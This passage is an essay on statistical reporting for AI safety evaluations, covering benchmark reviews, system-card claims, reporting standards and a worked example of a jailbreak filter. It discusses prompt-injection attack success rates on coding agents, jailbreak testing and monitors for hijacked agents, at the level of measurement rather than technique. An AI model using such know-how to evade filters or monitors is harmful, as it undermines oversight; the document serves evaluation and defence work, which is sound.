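The survey lists the first share as 10.9%, which is presumably a typo for 11.9%. No whole number of papers out of 42 gives 10.9%, but five papers give 11.9% and bring the total of the three groups to 42.

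Competitors can be at a disadvantage when a task doesn't state the formula for its metric. One team in a 2023 task trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers computed macro F1 from average precision and average recall, which is the higher-scoring of the two formulas in use.

The choice of metric can also decide which system wins. In a 2017 competition to classify the sentiment of tweets, two of the 37 systems tied for first place on macro recall. The fifth-place system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recall was between 64% and 70% on all three classes, while one winner's ranged from 51% to 88%. Opitz argues that someone who doesn't know how common each class will be might prefer the fifth-place system. The winner listed first has 555 citations and the other has 271, so even the order in which tied systems are listed may affect which work people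 notice, though citations are a very coarse measure of this.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 widely used AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, using each benchmark's paper, website and code. For 14 of the 24, the developers had neither evaluated the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. Only three benchmarks came with scripts that reproduced all their published results. The lowest score went to MMLU, a general-knowledge test whose results AI companies routinely quoted when they released new models.

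The largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read 522 papers and kept the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of these, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

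This share is probably roughly right, but most papers had only one main reviewer. On the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524 across all questions, which for a yes-or-no question means agreeing on 76% of papers. Reviewers presumably agreed more often on whether a paper had error bars than on whether its definitions were contested. The review also provides little evidence about alignment in particular, since only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, and it excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

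*BetterBench* found some statistics or repeated runs for ten of its 24 benchmarks, or 42%. The drop from 42% to 16% doesn't show that practice got worse, because *BetterBench* chose popular benchmarks and used sources beyond the papers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the 16% figure doesn't mean every other reported difference is noise. A 20-point gain on 5,000 items is convincing without a published confidence interval, and readers can calculate a rough one if the paper gives the counts.

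How benchmark builders choose their items affects what a confidence interval means. The usual standard error treats the items as random draws from a larger pool of questions. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of benchmarks relied purely on random sampling, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to get and another 27.0% used some. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Scores on it would not predict how a language model handles larger numbers, even if the interval around them were narrow.

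### Claims in recent system cards

AI companies publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that describe the tests and risks of a new model. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) counted 319 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, so many readers will rely on the summary.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary that compares the model with earlier ones mostly in words. Nobody would expect a summary to contain every detail, but how much each comparison means depends on details that a reader must look up:

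| Claim in the summary | What its meaning depends on |
|---|---|
| Election integrity results were slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, but within the margin of error | The size of the difference, and what the margin covers |
| The harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower | The number of requests, and the judge's errors on each model |
| Results were similar to or better than Claude Opus 5's on every reported prompt injection test | The number of attempts, and the rule for success |
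| The model refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of those tested | How often it helps with harmless security requests |

The sentence about election integrity also describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts, but gives no margin for that difference. Both differences are slight, so the favourable one should have an interval too.

The summary does supply the missing detail for the last row, which is that the model also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of those tested. A model that had only become more permissive would help more with both malicious and harmless requests, so the two rates can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 is better or worse at telling them apart. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare how often models refuse malicious requests when they refuse the same share of harmless ones.

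The number of attempts matters most for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Digital Applied, citing the Claude Fable 5 card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If these are shares of attempts, and all scenarios are equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios against Fable 5 and in 99% against Opus 4.8. The same improvement could then be reported as an 80% reduction per attempt or a 43% reduction per scenario. If the percentages are instead shares of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, both models are far safer than that. Anyone who quotes them needs to say whether they are shares of attempts or of scenarios.

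OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection, which is better than merging them into one safety score. For its tests of whether people can monitor the model, it has one section on aggregate findings and another on findings in each environment, so readers can check whether any environment had weak results despite a good average.

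Both companies revise their cards after publication and list the changes. Two days after release, Anthropic corrected model names on figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and fixed a small error in the description of a result. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the GPT-6 Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is true for statistical reasons alone, since even 100 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

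Readers also need a policy for details that they can't find. When Yang and colleagues audited leaderboards for leaked answers, they recorded a possible leak as closed only if they had complete evidence against it, and treated missing evidence as unknown. None of their 27 assessments met that standard. The same policy suits safety claims. If a developer doesn't state the number of attempts, a reader shouldn't assume that it was one.

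### Checklists, standards and law

Several standards already call for some of this information. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist, which has a question on whether the paper reports error bars or other evidence of statistical significance. Under the conference's guidelines, authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. The conference rejects papers without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to the question if they give an acceptable reason, such as the amount of computing required.

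REFORMS, a 2024 checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning, asks them to justify their metrics, report uncertainty and explain how they estimated it. STREAM, published in 2025, is closer to AI safety because it covers developers' reports of chemical and biological tests. It asks for the number of test items, the scoring method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Both are voluntary, as is NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations.

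The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing. The Act doesn't prescribe sample sizes, confidence intervals or rules for combining scores. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more detailed. It calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a judge that is often wrong, but they are far too few to estimate its error rate. If a judge is wrong on 10% of responses, five random samples will contain no errors 59% of the time.

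Researchers who study evaluations have made more specific requests. Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for attack success rates (ASRs) that researchers want to compare:

- Define precisely what the rate measures.
- Make sure that the estimands are comparable.
- Check that complying with the test prompts would really be harmful.
- Report the judge's performance separately for each target system and attack method.

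They support the last one with a case from another team's work, in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. This mistake was rare on other models, so an error rate averaged over all models would have hidden the problem. They exempt red teaming that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour, because a single example can be useful even if no rate is reported.

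For detectors of hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with precision at several stated attack rates. They also recommend setting thresholds without using the test data, and reporting the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless session and recall for each type of attack. They suggest a simple text classifier as a baseline, to show how well attacks can be detected from superficial wording alone. If a detector does poorly on a new benchmark, they recommend training and testing it within that benchmark to learn whether the task itself is too hard.

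Abbasi and colleagues also reported their work openly, releasing their code, their result files and every call to the monitor with its raw output and score. They had registered a prediction that the 95% interval for the monitor's precision at a 2% attack rate would stay below 50% on both benchmarks. The prediction held with Llama, but with Claude the interval on AgentDojo reached 59%, and they reported that the prediction had failed. Because they had registered it, readers can tell that the result was unexpected.

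### A minimum report for an alignment evaluation

These requests and the faults described in earlier sections suggest that an alignment evaluation should report nine things, each of which exposes a particular way of inflating a gain.

| Item | What to state | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The quantity claimed, and the systems and requests it applies to | A figure for ten attempts used to support a claim about one |
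| Formula and code | The order of averaging, the weights, and the treatment of undefined scores and dropped items | A score that changes with the batch size, or an unnamed version of macro F1 |
| Raw counts | Numerators and denominators for each system | Impossible scores, or a denominator that leaves out correct answers |
| Class mix | The share of attacks, the kinds of harmless items, and precision at several stated attack rates | High precision that comes from a test set full of attacks |
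| Attempts and success rule | The number of attempts for each method, and how many must succeed | One method with 392 attempts compared with another that had one |
| Judge error by system | The judge's misses and false alarms on human-labelled responses from each system | A difference between systems that comes from the judge |
| Seeds | How many there were, what each one changed, and the result for every seed | The best of five runs presented as typical |
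| Coverage of the interval | Which of the items, responses, judges and training runs varied | Error bars from reruns presented as if they covered new prompts |
| Item-level results | The verdict on every attempt at every item, with a label for related items | Any mistake in combining the verdicts |

Item-level results are the most valuable of the nine. With these results and the formula, a reader can recompute the raw counts, try other success rules, pair the systems on the same prompts and correct for clusters of similar prompts. Item-level results can't show the judge's errors, the effect of retraining or the real attack rate, so the report needs to cover those separately.

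Evaluators have to decide early what to record. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, evaluators usually can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards unless the original experimenters kept very detailed logs. In their own case study, Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the available logs were not enough.

Evaluators should also choose the main metric, the success rule and the standard for an acceptable judge before they see the results. Yang and colleagues did most of this. They decided to rely on their scoring program only if human labels showed that it was sensitive enough, but they set no minimum, so a finding that the program caught 60% of the positives would have been open to dispute. The labels could not establish sufficient sensitivity for either model, and the researchers did not count this inconclusive result as a pass.

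An evaluation that can't supply all nine items may still be useful. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix with an explanation for every skipped item, and the same would work for these nine. A reader can judge what the result supports from an explanation such as "One training seed, because each run costs $2 million."

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that a new filter stops 80% of jailbreaks, and that 95% of what it blocks is a real attack. The developer sent 400 harmful requests to a chatbot ten times each, with and without the filter, and an automated judge graded the 8,000 responses. People also labelled a random sample of 1,000 responses with the filter and 1,000 without it.

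| | Without the filter | With the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge called harmful | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 80% |
| Harmful responses, corrected with human labels | 10.6% | 3.0% | 72% |
| Requests with at least one response judged harmful in ten attempts | 120 of 400 (30%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 60% |

The correction matters because the judge misses a larger share of harmful responses when the filter is on. In the sample without the filter, people found 106 harmful responses, and the judge missed 11 of them. In the sample with the filter, they found 30, and the judge missed 15. The judge also flagged five harmless responses in each sample. This pattern is plausible whenever a filter and a judge look for similar signs of harm, because harmful responses that get past the filter are then likely to get past the judge too.

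In a test on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations, the filter blocked 760 attacks and 40 harmless conversations, so 95% of the conversations it blocked were attacks. If 2% of real conversations were attacks, that share would fall to 28%, and if 0.1% were, it would fall to about 2%.

The developer could instead write:

> On 400 harmful requests, the filter reduced the share of harmful responses from 10.6% to 3.0%, a fall of 7.6 percentage points (95% interval: 5.5 to 9.7). With ten attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one response judged harmful fell from 30% to 12% (not corrected for judge errors). The filter blocked 76% of attacks and 4% of harmless conversations. If 2% of conversations were attacks, about 28% of blocked conversations would be attacks. The results are for one trained filter. The interval covers the choice of requests, the sampling of responses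 and the human labelling, but not retraining or new types of attack.

An appendix would contain the formula, the code, the judge's errors on each version and a file of verdicts. The filter still looks worthwhile, and customers can see from the new version that the filter would wrongly block about one harmless conversation in 25. Many customers would care more about that than about either figure in the original announcement.

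### Objections to fuller reporting

Most of the nine items need no new experiments, because the evaluator already knows the formula, the counts, the class mix and the number of attempts. The most common objection is that retraining a large model several times can be unaffordable and human labelling takes time. Labelling the 2,000 responses in the example would take about 33 hours at one minute each. A developer that can't afford more training seeds can report that it used only one and limit the claim to the released model. Reuel and colleagues warn that some of their own criteria, such as involving domain experts, are harder for researchers with few resources and connections. Any standard should therefore allow a small group to state which items it did not complete, but require more from a company that spends millions of dollars on training.

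A second worry is that people will fill in checklists without changing what they do. Bean and colleagues' review gives this some support. It covers six conferences, including NeurIPS, which has used its checklist since 2021. Most of the papers reviewed are recent, yet only 16% used any statistics. The overall figure can't show whether NeurIPS papers did better than the others, or whether the share would have been even lower without the checklist.

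Scoring the answers to a checklist creates its own aggregation problem. *BetterBench* scores each criterion from 0 to 15, averages the scores with equal weight, and treats a mean of 10 as reasonably good. A benchmark with no statistics can make up the lost points with a quick-start guide and a clear licence. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the scores this way, but argue that a benchmark which meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. That is true, but meeting the easy criteria doesn't help a reader who needs to know whether a gain is real.

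The best remedy is to ask for numbers and files instead of a "yes". Anyone can tick a box to say that the statistics are appropriate, but readers can catch a carelessly faked table of counts by checking whether the published scores follow from it. Software could run this check automatically on every submission. Journals and conferences could also require the item-level file before they accept a paper.

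Publishing harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks can help attackers, and publishing a benchmark's answers can let a model train on them and score well without being any better. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches about 20 tasks from a coding benchmark. Of these searches, 35 returned a page linked to the task among the top ten results, and seven led directly to the solution.

Evaluators can avoid most of the risk by publishing verdicts without the prompts or responses. Readers could recompute every rate in the filter example, except the human correction, from a file that lists an anonymous number for each request, its category, the attempt number and the verdict. Adding the human labels would let them recompute the correction too. Outside readers still couldn't check whether the verdicts were right, so a trusted party, such as a government institute, would need access to a random sample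 of the prompts and responses. If the verdicts would reveal that one type of attack works especially well, the developer can hold back that category until it has fixed the weakness.

People who make decisions often want one number. A board can't weigh nine items for each of 50 tests, and an executive who receives a long table may pick the most convenient row. Opitz recommends presenting more than one number and naming several winners if no metric has a strong case. That works for a research competition, but a company has to make a single decision about whether to release a model.

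The board can use one number if it chooses that number before the test to fit the decision. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, where one success may be enough, the board might ask for the upper end of the interval for best-of-100 ASR. For a monitor whose alarms people must review, it might ask for recall at the number of false alarms the staff can handle. The report should still include the other results for readers who face different decisions.
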